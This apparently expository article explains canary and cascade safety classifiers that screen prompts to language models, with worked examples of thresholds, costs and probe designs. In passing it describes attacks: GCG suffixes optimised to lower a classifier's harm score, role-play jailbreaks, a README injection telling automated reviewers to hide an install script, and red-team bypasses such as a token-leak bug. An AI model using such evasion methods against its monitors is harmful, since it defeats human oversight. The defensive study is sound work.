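# Canary classifiers for detecting harmful prompts to language models

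## What a canary classifier is and where it sits

A canary classifier is an additional detector that examines the prompts people send to a language model and raises an alarm when a prompt looks harmful or when the regular safety filter seems to have missed a harmful one. It is named after the canaries that miners took underground, which collapsed from gas before the miners could sense it. Most companies that offer chatbots or AI agents already put a safety filter in front of the *main model*, the language model that answers the user. The filter that normally decides whether a prompt gets through is the *primary classifier*. A canary runs alongside it and raises alarms but doesn't block prompts.

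A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken refusal. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes a test of classifiers as blocking filters in front of a Llama model. PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies, still succeeded more than half the time. When the filter was OpenAI's classifier, refusals also rose markedly on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A person whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer, whereas a mistaken warning takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or leads to one more automatic check. A canary can therefore flag a prompt on weaker evidence than would justify a refusal, provided that somebody has time to deal with the alarms.

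Whether a model is a canary depends on how it is used, not how it is built. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, uses the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to flag and block unsafe prompts. The same model served as a canary in the most detailed study to use the term, a single-author preprint. Canaries are usually small or cheap to run, but this one had 8 billion parameters, while the primary classifier had 86 million. Cloud providers let customers change a classifier's role with a setting. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists a block action and a detect mode, which returns the finding but takes no action. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a similar "annotate only" setting for customers with approval.

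The term "canary classifier" has no settled meaning. In the preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) uses it for a second classifier whose scores the operator compares with the primary's, and describes its output as "alerts, not automatic decisions". Developers have used the word "canary" more loosely. In cutwell's *Canary* (2023), it is a weak language model that receives each prompt first, as a decoy. *Canary* from GitHub Next, the research group of the software company GitHub, is a low-cost gate in front of an AI agent, and it blocks whenever its detectors give no clear result. Strictly speaking, the gate is a filter, and cutwell's decoy is partly one too, since only prompts that pass it go on to the main model.

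Two other techniques share the "canary" name but differ from canary classifiers. A canary token is a secret marker string that a developer hides in a model's instructions, so that if the string appears in an answer, the developer knows the instructions have leaked (Walker, *Prompt Injection Canary Tokens*, 2026). The CANARY method (Parekh, *CANARY*, 2026) is mainly for auditing models. It compares a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to find out whether someone slipped harmful examples into the training data.

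### What it has to catch

Some harmful prompts are plain requests for something dangerous. The harder cases are attacks.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has a perfect defence against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose. For instance, the user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, then asks the character the forbidden question.

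*Prompt injection* is text meant to replace the instructions a model's operator gave it. It may come from the user or from a document the model has to process. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update whose README file contains instructions for automated reviewers to call the package benign and not to mention a new script that runs during installation. Such instructions don't have to mention a dangerous subject, so a detector that looks only for dangerous subjects can miss them.

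Safety classifiers commonly give each prompt a *harm score* from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely harmful. An *optimised suffix* is a short string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, that an attacker appends to a high-scoring harmful prompt to lower its score. A search program proposes replacement tokens using the classifier's gradient, which indicates how the score would respond to small changes in the input. It tries a batch of them, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. Leong used a standard version of this search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), with 20-token suffixes, and pushed 47 of 100 prompts from above 0.5 to below it on the primary classifier. The full harmful request remains in the prompt, followed by what looks like gibberish. Because the search fits the suffix to one classifier, a second classifier may still give the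 prompt a high score, which is the main reason for comparing the two.

### One prompt through a deployment

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a request for help breaking into a company's payroll system, followed by an optimised suffix. The application passes the text to the primary classifier, which returns a harm score of 0.04. The operator blocks at 0.5 and above, so the prompt goes through. The canary receives the same text and returns 0.91. Since the operator has set the canary to warn, the prompt still goes through, but an alarm is sent to a reviewer or another program.

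The main model now has the prompt. It may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such requests, or it may write an answer. Another filter may check that answer before the user sees it. The application then logs the time, the two scores, the verdict and the alarm. Without the canary, the log entry would hold only a score of 0.04 and look like thousands of entries for harmless prompts.

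In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe how Cloudflare's product arranges these steps. The firewall sits between the public and a customer's model and sends each prompt to several detectors at once, including one for personal data and another, Llama Guard 3, for unsafe topics. Because the detectors run in parallel, the total delay is that of the slowest one, not the sum of them all. After two seconds the firewall proceeds with whatever results it has, which keeps the service fast but means that a slow detector may contribute nothing on a given prompt. The customer writes rules that either log or block prompts by category. The log records the detectors' findings but not the text of the prompt. This protects users' privacy, but anyone who investigates an alarm later cannot tell from the log alone whether it was right.

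### Before, alongside or after the main model

If the canary must finish before the main model starts, the operator can stop an answer before paying to generate it. But every user has to wait, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. Leong timed a primary classifier and a canary on 200 queries, using the language models gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 in the two roles. The median time was 667 milliseconds for the primary, 1,153 for the canary, and 1,831 for the two run in sequence. The slowest 5% of sequential runs took more than 2,674 milliseconds. Leong calculates that running the two in parallel would take about 1.2 seconds, but did not measure it. The canary also cost more, at 22 cents per thousand queries against less than 2 cents for the primary. These figures are for general-purpose language models called over a network; a small classifier on the operator's own machines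 would normally be faster and cheaper.

The canary can also start at the same time as the main model. The user notices little or no delay if the canary finishes first; otherwise, the application can hold the finished answer until the score arrives. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes this as the default but warns that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. With a chatbot, this wastes a little money. An agent, however, may already have sent an email or changed a file, and holding back its final answer does not undo that. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends running the check first when starting the main agent is too costly or too risky, and in parallel when speed matters more.

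Holding an answer is harder when the application displays it piece by piece as the model writes. Filters on answers face the same problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode in which the service holds back each piece of text until the scan is complete. Microsoft's asynchronous filter released the text immediately and sent its signal afterwards. Microsoft (2023) warned that users might see some harmful passages in the meantime, and restricted the feature to approved customers.

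A canary that runs afterwards, on the log, adds no delay, so it can be a slow and costly model. It can read the answer and the rest of the conversation as well as the prompt, if the operator stores them. It can only warn, because the answer has already been sent. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method of this general kind at Anthropic, in which a language model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries to show patterns across many interactions. This method also trades speed for breadth, though it is not a canary classifier in Leong's sense.

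### Early for one prompt, early for the traffic

"Early warning" has two meanings in this field. A warning about a single prompt is early if it comes before the answer has done any harm, which requires a canary that runs before or alongside the main model. A warning about the traffic as a whole is early if it comes before a new form of misuse has spread. This second kind is meant to help with later attempts, since the first people to try the misuse may well have received their answers already.

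Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak wording on a forum, and each prompt that copies it scores 0.3, well below the threshold for any action. If most prompts to the service score around 0.02, a hundred scores near 0.3 in one afternoon are a sign that something has changed. A detector of such changes needs a record of past scores and a number of new ones before it can react, and it does not classify individual users.

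Operators want the second kind of warning because a failing classifier looks much like a working one. Leong notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error message. The drop shows only when people label a sample of prompts by hand, which may happen days or weeks later. Anthropic treats the two tasks separately. *Building safeguards for Claude* lists real-time policy enforcement and identifying novel misuse as distinct layers of the company's work. Anthropic's safety report on the ASL-3 standard (a set of stricter protections for more capable models) describes plans for real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and rapid response under separate headings.

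### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A harm score triggers a block or an alarm only when it reaches a *threshold* chosen by the operator. Some services leave that choice entirely to the customer. For example, the check described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a number between 0 and 1 and never blocks anything itself.

Any threshold produces both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. *F1* is twice the product of precision and detection rate, divided by their sum, and is high only if both are high.

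The table applies one imaginary classifier to 1,000 invented prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

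At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 125 prompts, of which 80 are harmful, so its precision is 64%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes 36 of the 45 false alarms but lets 20 more harmful prompts through. F1 is 0.71 in both cases, so it doesn't help an operator choose between them. The choice depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If the system refuses them outright, 45 false alarms may be too many. If a second, better check examines them, even the 275 alarms at a threshold of 0.2 may be acceptable, since only 5 harmful prompts are missed. Leong's recipe for a canary is to measure how the scores behave on harmless traffic, decide what false-positive rate is tolerable, and set the threshold to match. Precision falls if harmful prompts are rarer than the one in ten assumed in the table.

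Published figures vary just as much with the choice of test prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports results for a small network that uses the internal numerical states of Llama 3.1 8B as input instead of the text. The design reached an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many jailbreaks, but 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS, two other safety datasets. On each of those two, its detection rate was 0.814, so it missed nearly one harmful example in five.

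## How a classifier turns a prompt into a harm score

A developer can score each prompt for harm in four main ways: fine-tune a small text encoder, ask a guard model a yes-or-no question, attach a probe to the main model, or ask a general-purpose language model to write a number. These methods differ in speed, price, how much access to the main model they need, and how much work it takes to change the rules for what counts as harmful.

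### A fine-tuned text encoder

Leong's primary classifier uses DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder, which is a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers. It splits the prompt into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these lists, taking account of the tokens on both sides. A final component, the classification head, multiplies the result by learned weights to produce one raw number, or *logit*, for "harmful" and another for "harmless". The softmax function converts the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of "harmful" is the harm score. Leong fine-tuned the encoder on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts, in about two hours on an Apple computer.

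Encoders are fast. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that a classifier built on DeBERTa-v3-base takes a median of 11.6 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 387.4 for Llama Guard 3 on the same graphics card. The developers trained the DeBERTa classifier with a limit of 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, which is short for a prompt that includes a pasted document.

Some encoders are nearly as accurate as much larger models. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the label names as part of its input. In one pass, it gives an overall verdict of safe or unsafe and a separate score for each of 14 kinds of harm. Its F1 averaged 87.7% on five sets of test prompts, compared with 89.4% for the best of the larger guard models tested and 82.5% for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The encoder took 26 to 73 milliseconds,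 depending on the length of the text, while an 8-billion-parameter guard model took 423 to 486.

That 87.7% depends on combining the scores so that a prompt counts as unsafe if either the overall verdict or any harm category flags it. The overall verdict alone gave 87.0%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, however, the combined rule lowered F1 by 4 points. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute such losses to false alarms on borderline prompts, which a canary can tolerate better than a blocking filter can.

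The prompts a small encoder catches depend heavily on its training data. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter encoder designed mainly to detect adversarial prompts. Its F1 score was 41.4% on WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, but only 0.2% on the first version of AEGIS, which consists largely of ordinary harmful content.

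### A guard model that answers yes or no

Llama Guard, from 2023, introduced the guard model: a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or an answer breaks a set of rules. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a recent example from the French company Mistral, with 3 billion parameters. Its input has an instruction that says how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to check. A language model normally calculates a logit for every token that could come next. Shieldstral needs only the logits for "yes" and "no", which give the harm score:

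score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 1.2 and the logit for "no" is −0.8. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the score is 3.32 / 3.77, or about 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 5.2 and 3.2 would give the same score. Equal logits give 0.5, which is also Shieldstral's default threshold. The share of prompts scoring 0.88 that are harmful may not be 88%, so the operator has to check the scores against labelled prompts to find it.

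On text benchmarks covering prompts, answers and many languages, Shieldstral's average F1 was 84.9%, the same as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B, 83.3% for Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. Mistral ran this comparison of its own product with the others, and a lead of about a point is weak evidence of which top model would do best on a particular service.

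A guard model responds much faster when it answers in one word. Zaratiana and colleagues timed ShieldGemma, a 27-billion-parameter guard that answers yes or no, at 85 milliseconds on short texts. Qwen3Guard-8B is less than a third of the size but took 426 milliseconds because it writes out a structured verdict. GPT-OSS-Safeguard takes even longer because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

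### An activation probe

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 entries. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, and *b* is a learned constant. The term w·h is the sum of each entry of *h* multiplied by its matching weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 2.0, the score is 0.88. This matches the guard model example, since the guard's formula is equivalent to a sigmoid of the difference between its two logits.

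The main model already computes its hidden states, so a probe that reads them adds little work. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives a latency of 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its probe took 26 milliseconds when run by itself and about 4 when it shared a pass that the main model was already making. But the operator needs access to the main model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have. The operator also generally needs a new probe for each new main model.

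A prompt has many tokens, so a probe needs a way to combine many hidden states into one score. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested three ways at Anthropic:

- The mean-token probe averages the hidden states and scores the average. If only ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are dangerous, they make up just 1% of that average.
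- The EMA probe (for "exponential moving average") scores each token and keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half. The final score is the highest value that the running average reaches. If those ten tokens are consecutive and score 0.95 while all the others score 0.02, the running average climbs to 0.89 after four of them and almost to 0.95 after ten.
- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and scores only the hidden state of the last token.

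The researchers also copied the final layer of the main model and retrained the copy to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the main model's earlier layers, so the two share most of their computation. Because only the copy is retrained, the main model's behaviour doesn't change. For comparison, the researchers trained smaller separate models from the same family. All the detectors had to pick out prompts seeking help with biological weapons.

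| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% separate model |
| EMA probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% separate models |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% separate models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Similar to the 25% separate model |
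| Separate smaller models | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Used for comparison |

Three of the compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the details of the main model's architecture. Performance here means the detection rate at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the ranges below and above 1% weighted equally. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The detectors that need little compute also worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system.

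About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system, and had gotten harmful answers from a model. But the red-teamers were attacking other classifiers and didn't know about the new ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say that adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers adjust their prompts to the detector, is still needed before anyone relies on the results. They add that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked.

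A probe can be nonlinear. *Safety Beyond the Interface*, from September 2026, used a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The network's input is the language model's final-layer hidden state for the last token of the prompt. It ran in under a millisecond.

Yang and colleagues' method, Prefix Probing, also relies on the main model but uses its output probabilities instead of its hidden states. It measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and how likely it is to begin by agreeing. The score is the average log-probability of the refusal openings minus that of the agreement openings. Because the score can fall outside 0 to 1, the operator has to set a threshold on the score's own scale.

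The server can store its calculations for the prompt and reuse them for each opening. This cut the added time from 24–246 milliseconds to 3–15 milliseconds, depending on the model. Average F1 ranged from 78.6% to 86.1% on eight main models, compared with 85.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The wording of the openings matters a great deal. With Qwen3-8B, hand-written openings ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while openings found by automated search did so 84% of the time.

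A jailbreak that makes the main model less likely to refuse should also lower the harm score from Prefix Probing. The results are consistent with this weakness but don't prove it. Yang and colleagues compared Prefix Probing on three main models with guard models. On WildGuardTest, Prefix Probing scored between 80.8% and 82.1%, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 89.7%. Averaged over all five datasets, the two methods scored about the same.

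### A general model asked for a rating

An operator can also skip training and ask a general-purpose language model to rate each prompt. Leong used the instruction "Rate safety risk 0.0–1.0, reply with only a number" and turned off random variation in the answers. A program then extracts the number from the reply. The model generates this score as text, whereas a guard's score is computed directly from its logits, so the program also needs a rule for replies that are empty or contain no number.

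Directly asking a language model whether a prompt is harmful can work about as well as using a trained guard. Yang and colleagues tried this with eight open models and got average F1 scores between 82.9% and 86.7%. The best dedicated guards in the same tests scored 85.6%. The main drawbacks are price and delay, as Leong's timings showed. But attackers can't compute gradients for a model whose weights are private, which is one reason Leong tried such models as canaries.

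### Where the labels come from

Encoders, guard models and activation probes all learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts their weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If a prompt's score is *p*, the penalty is −ln(p) when the prompt is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. A score of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13 if the prompt was harmful and 2.12 if it was harmless, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

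Public datasets supply many of the labels, but they categorize harm differently and contain errors. Calvi and colleagues turned public data into 45.2 million yes-or-no questions about texts. They had a language model check the labels and discarded the examples where it disagreed. In other cases, a model supplies the labels. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 to label the kind of harm and the jailbreak strategy in unsafe examples. Both approaches save human work, but the classifier may learn the mistakes of the model that labelled or checked its training data.

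Developers can also start with a written policy and generate examples from it. Claude 3.5 models wrote the roughly 70,000 prompts in Anthropic's study, following a "constitution" that describes permitted and restricted content. Half were requests for information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. The researchers then varied the prompts by putting them into jailbreak templates, translating them or converting them into ciphers. Because the models wrote each prompt to be either harmful or harmless, nobody had to label it afterwards. However, the classifier may learn quirks of machine-written prompts that real users' prompts don't have.

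Mistral's 4.4 million synthetic text examples train Shieldstral to distinguish between closely related rules. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it breaks one rule but not a similar one. For instance, the new text might describe a physical assault but not a kidnapping. The language model also writes a question about each rule, and Shieldstral learns to answer "yes" to the one about assault and "no" to the one about kidnapping for the same text. A model that could only detect that the text was harmful would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

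### Changing the rules without retraining

A standard encoder has a fixed set of outputs, so adding a category means collecting new labels and retraining. Shieldstral instead receives the rule as part of its input, phrased as a question. A cybersecurity research tool and a mental health service can run the same model with different questions, and either operator can change the wording at any time. The operator still has to test each new wording, since even a small change may affect the scores.

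Calvi and colleagues tested how well Shieldstral applies unfamiliar rules, using 52 narrow categories they drew up separately from the training categories. In each pair of test texts, one broke the rule in question and the other broke only a related rule. Shieldstral's F1 score was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and, according to The Decoder, 91.8% for Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B. The other two models wrote out their reasoning first, which makes them slower.

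The synthetic pairs account for much of this result. In a related test, a version trained only on public data had a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the violations it reported were real, but it found only 46% of all violations. Adding the synthetic pairs raised the share it found to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. Blending the weights of differently trained versions brought precision back to 92%, and the blended model found 86% of violations.

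The test probably overstates the model's ability somewhat. Language models generated both the training and test pairs in a similar way, and 10 of the 12 broad test classes roughly matched a class in training. The result is therefore better evidence that Shieldstral can adapt when the boundary of a familiar kind of harm changes than that it can recognise an entirely new kind.

### Why scores differ between datasets

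*Safety Beyond the Interface* reports an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, but it used only the dataset's "vanilla" prompts, about 100,000 plain requests without jailbreaks. The researchers left resistance to attacks for future work. BeaverTails, where the score was only 82.7%, is harder partly because its labels apply to questions together with their answers. A harmful question with a harmless answer may be labeled safe, and a detector that receives only the question cannot take the answer into account.

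BeaverTails is also hard for larger models. In earlier results that the paper reports, GPT-4 scored 86.1% and the best 7-billion-parameter guard model scored 89.9%. Much of the gap in scores between the two datasets therefore seems to come from the datasets rather than the probe.

The same model gets very different scores in different papers. Llama Guard 4's average F1 is 69.1% in Mistral's tests, 74.6% in Yang and colleagues' and 82.5% on Zaratiana and colleagues' prompts. The papers use different datasets and don't all calculate F1 in the same way. A difference of a few points between scores from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

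A classifier's test scores can also fall sharply when the prompts come from sources it wasn't trained on. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested simple classifiers that count words and run on ordinary processors. A fine-tuned DeBERTa cost 45 times as much per request as one of them. When the training and test prompts came from the same nine sources, the best simple classifier came within a point of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model. When trained on four sources and tested on the other five, every simple classifier fell below an F1 of 43%.

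Word-counting classifiers are an extreme case, since they give almost no weight to words they didn't see in training. They labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence. This is a particular problem for a canary, because a modestly lower threshold would have caught few of those attacks.

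## Cheap screening followed by a stronger check

A canary's false alarms do the least harm when another classifier can correct them. In a *cascade*, a detector that uses little compute (the screen) examines every prompt, and a slower, more accurate classifier (the check) examines only the prompts that the screen flags. The operator sets the screen's threshold low so that it misses few harmful prompts, although it will also flag many harmless ones. The check then clears most of the harmless prompts, and the system blocks only the prompts that remain flagged.

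*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 method for detecting objects in images used a layer that needed little computation to reject most negative examples and saved the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

### What a cascade costs and what it catches

The expected cost of a cascade is:

cost per prompt = c1 + p·c2

Here c1 is the cost of screening one prompt, c2 is the cost of checking one, and p is the share of all prompts that the screen passes to the check. The detection rate is:

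overall detection rate = d1·d2

The screen flags a share d1 of all harmful prompts, and the check confirms a share d2 of those, so together they catch d1 × d2 of all harmful prompts. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Screening costs 0.01 cents per prompt and checking costs 0.2 cents. The screen flags 96% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. The check confirms as harmful 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

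| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 99,000 | – |
| Flagged by the screen | 960 | 4,950 | $10.00 |
| Confirmed by the check | 864 | 99 | $11.82 |

The check receives 5,910 prompts, so p is 5.91% and the total cost is $21.82. Running the check on every prompt would cost $200. Precision rises from 16% after the screen to 90% after the check.

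The cascade catches 86.4% of the harmful prompts. The screen misses 40, and the check misses another 96. A better check could recover some or all of those 96, but not the 40 it never receives, so even a perfect check would raise the detection rate only to 96%.

An operator who tests the check on its own may get the wrong value for d2. Suppose the screen misses 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the check would catch 900 of the 1,000 if it saw them all. The cascade catches 900 if the check would also have missed those 40, but only 860 if it would have caught all of them. Multiplying the two detection rates, 96% and 90%, gives 864 of the 1,000, which is right only if the check does equally well on the harmful prompts the screen flags and the ones it misses.

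Lowering the screen's threshold recovers some of the losses but raises the total cost. If the screen now flags 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, the check receives 20,790 prompts and the total cost rises to $51.58. If the check still confirms 90% of the harmful prompts it receives, the cascade catches 27 more of them for about $30 extra. The real gain may be smaller, because prompts that barely reach the threshold are often hard for the check to classify too.

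A cascade saves money as long as p is below 1 − c1/c2. In this example the limit is 95%, so the cascade saves money even if the screen passes on most of the traffic. If the screen costs half as much as the check, it must pass on less than half the traffic.

### Other rules for passing prompts on

A threshold on the harm score is not the only possible rule. *SafeHarbor* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, skips its expensive check only when a prompt has a low harm score and also closely resembles a known harmless prompt. It measures resemblance by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating:

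similarity = 1 − (distance between the two embeddings)² / 2

Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. An operator might let a prompt skip the stronger check only if its harm score is below 0.2 and its similarity is above 0.8. A prompt with a harm score of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9 would then skip the check. A prompt with the same harm score but a similarity of 0.3 would go to a language model, which judges whether the prompt violates a prohibition or falls under an exemption.

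This rule offers some protection when the screen gives unfamiliar attacks low scores, but it also sends unusual, harmless prompts to the check, which raises p. An attack worded much like a harmless prompt could still pass the screen without being sent to the check.

*Membrane* (2026), another defence for agents, applies a similar division of labour to a memory of attack strategies. An embedding search retrieves every stored record that might be relevant, including many that aren't. A language model then labels each record as applying, possibly applying or not applying to the prompt, and a guard model uses the remaining records to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. The embedding search, which takes little compute, narrows down the evidence for the guard but doesn't reduce the number of prompts the guard has to check.

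### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's best-known defence against jailbreaks, which used two fine-tuned language models as blocking filters. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the main model's answer as it was generated, updating a harm score at every token so that the service could stop the answer partway through. Neither filter passed doubtful cases to a stronger classifier, as a cascade would, so each false alarm led to a refusal.

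Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. The attackers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed because of a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the answer filter raised a flag.

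The prototype refused many more requests than later versions did, so Sharma and colleagues built more practical classifiers. With these, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the main model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

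### Why it helps to read the prompt and the answer together

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. "Double the second one and leave out the third" might come from a cake recipe or from instructions for a weapon, and a filter that reads only the answer cannot tell which. Likewise, the purpose of an obscure prompt may become clear only when the main model starts to answer it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited both gaps. Such attacks often make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

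Anthropic replaced the two filters with one *exchange classifier*, which assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the answer alongside the prompt as the main model writes. This classifier was larger than the old answer filter, so the safeguards used 50% more compute. Anthropic used cascades to reduce this.

### From two language models to a probe

In Anthropic's first cascade, both the screen and the check were exchange classifiers. The check was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the screen was an internal model about a third of its size and cost. The researchers set the screen's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from past red-teaming. The screen then sent about 10% of traffic to the check.

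These figures fit the cost formula. If the check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the screen uses about 0.33, and the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. The screen accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Total compute was 5.4 times lower than for the single exchange classifier, but much of this reduction came from a more efficient check, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

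The screen accounted for most of the remaining compute, so the production system screens with a linear probe on the internal states of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. With c1 close to zero, the average compute is roughly p·c2. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the stronger check, so the average is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43. The researchers also report a roughly eightfold saving.

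The probe monitors each exchange while the main model writes. When its score exceeds a threshold, the fine-tuned Haiku model assesses the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2.0, equivalent to a harm score of 0.88, and the classifier's is −3.0, equivalent to 0.05. The final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. The classifier's logit can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it is large enough in the opposite direction.

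Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from past red-teaming, their combined score let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and it did better than a combination of two separate language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In a cascade, these false alarms mostly mean that the stronger check has to run more often.

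According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a different kind of screen, a fast classifier that determines whether content is about a high-risk subject such as biology. Only content on those subjects goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute. The screen doesn't have to recognise a jailbreak, but it presumably sends many ordinary homework questions to the second classifier.

### How well Anthropic's cascades performed

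Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that obtained answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, with the separate filters as 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
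| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The savings are large and consistent with the arithmetic. Anthropic estimates that the probe cascade adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

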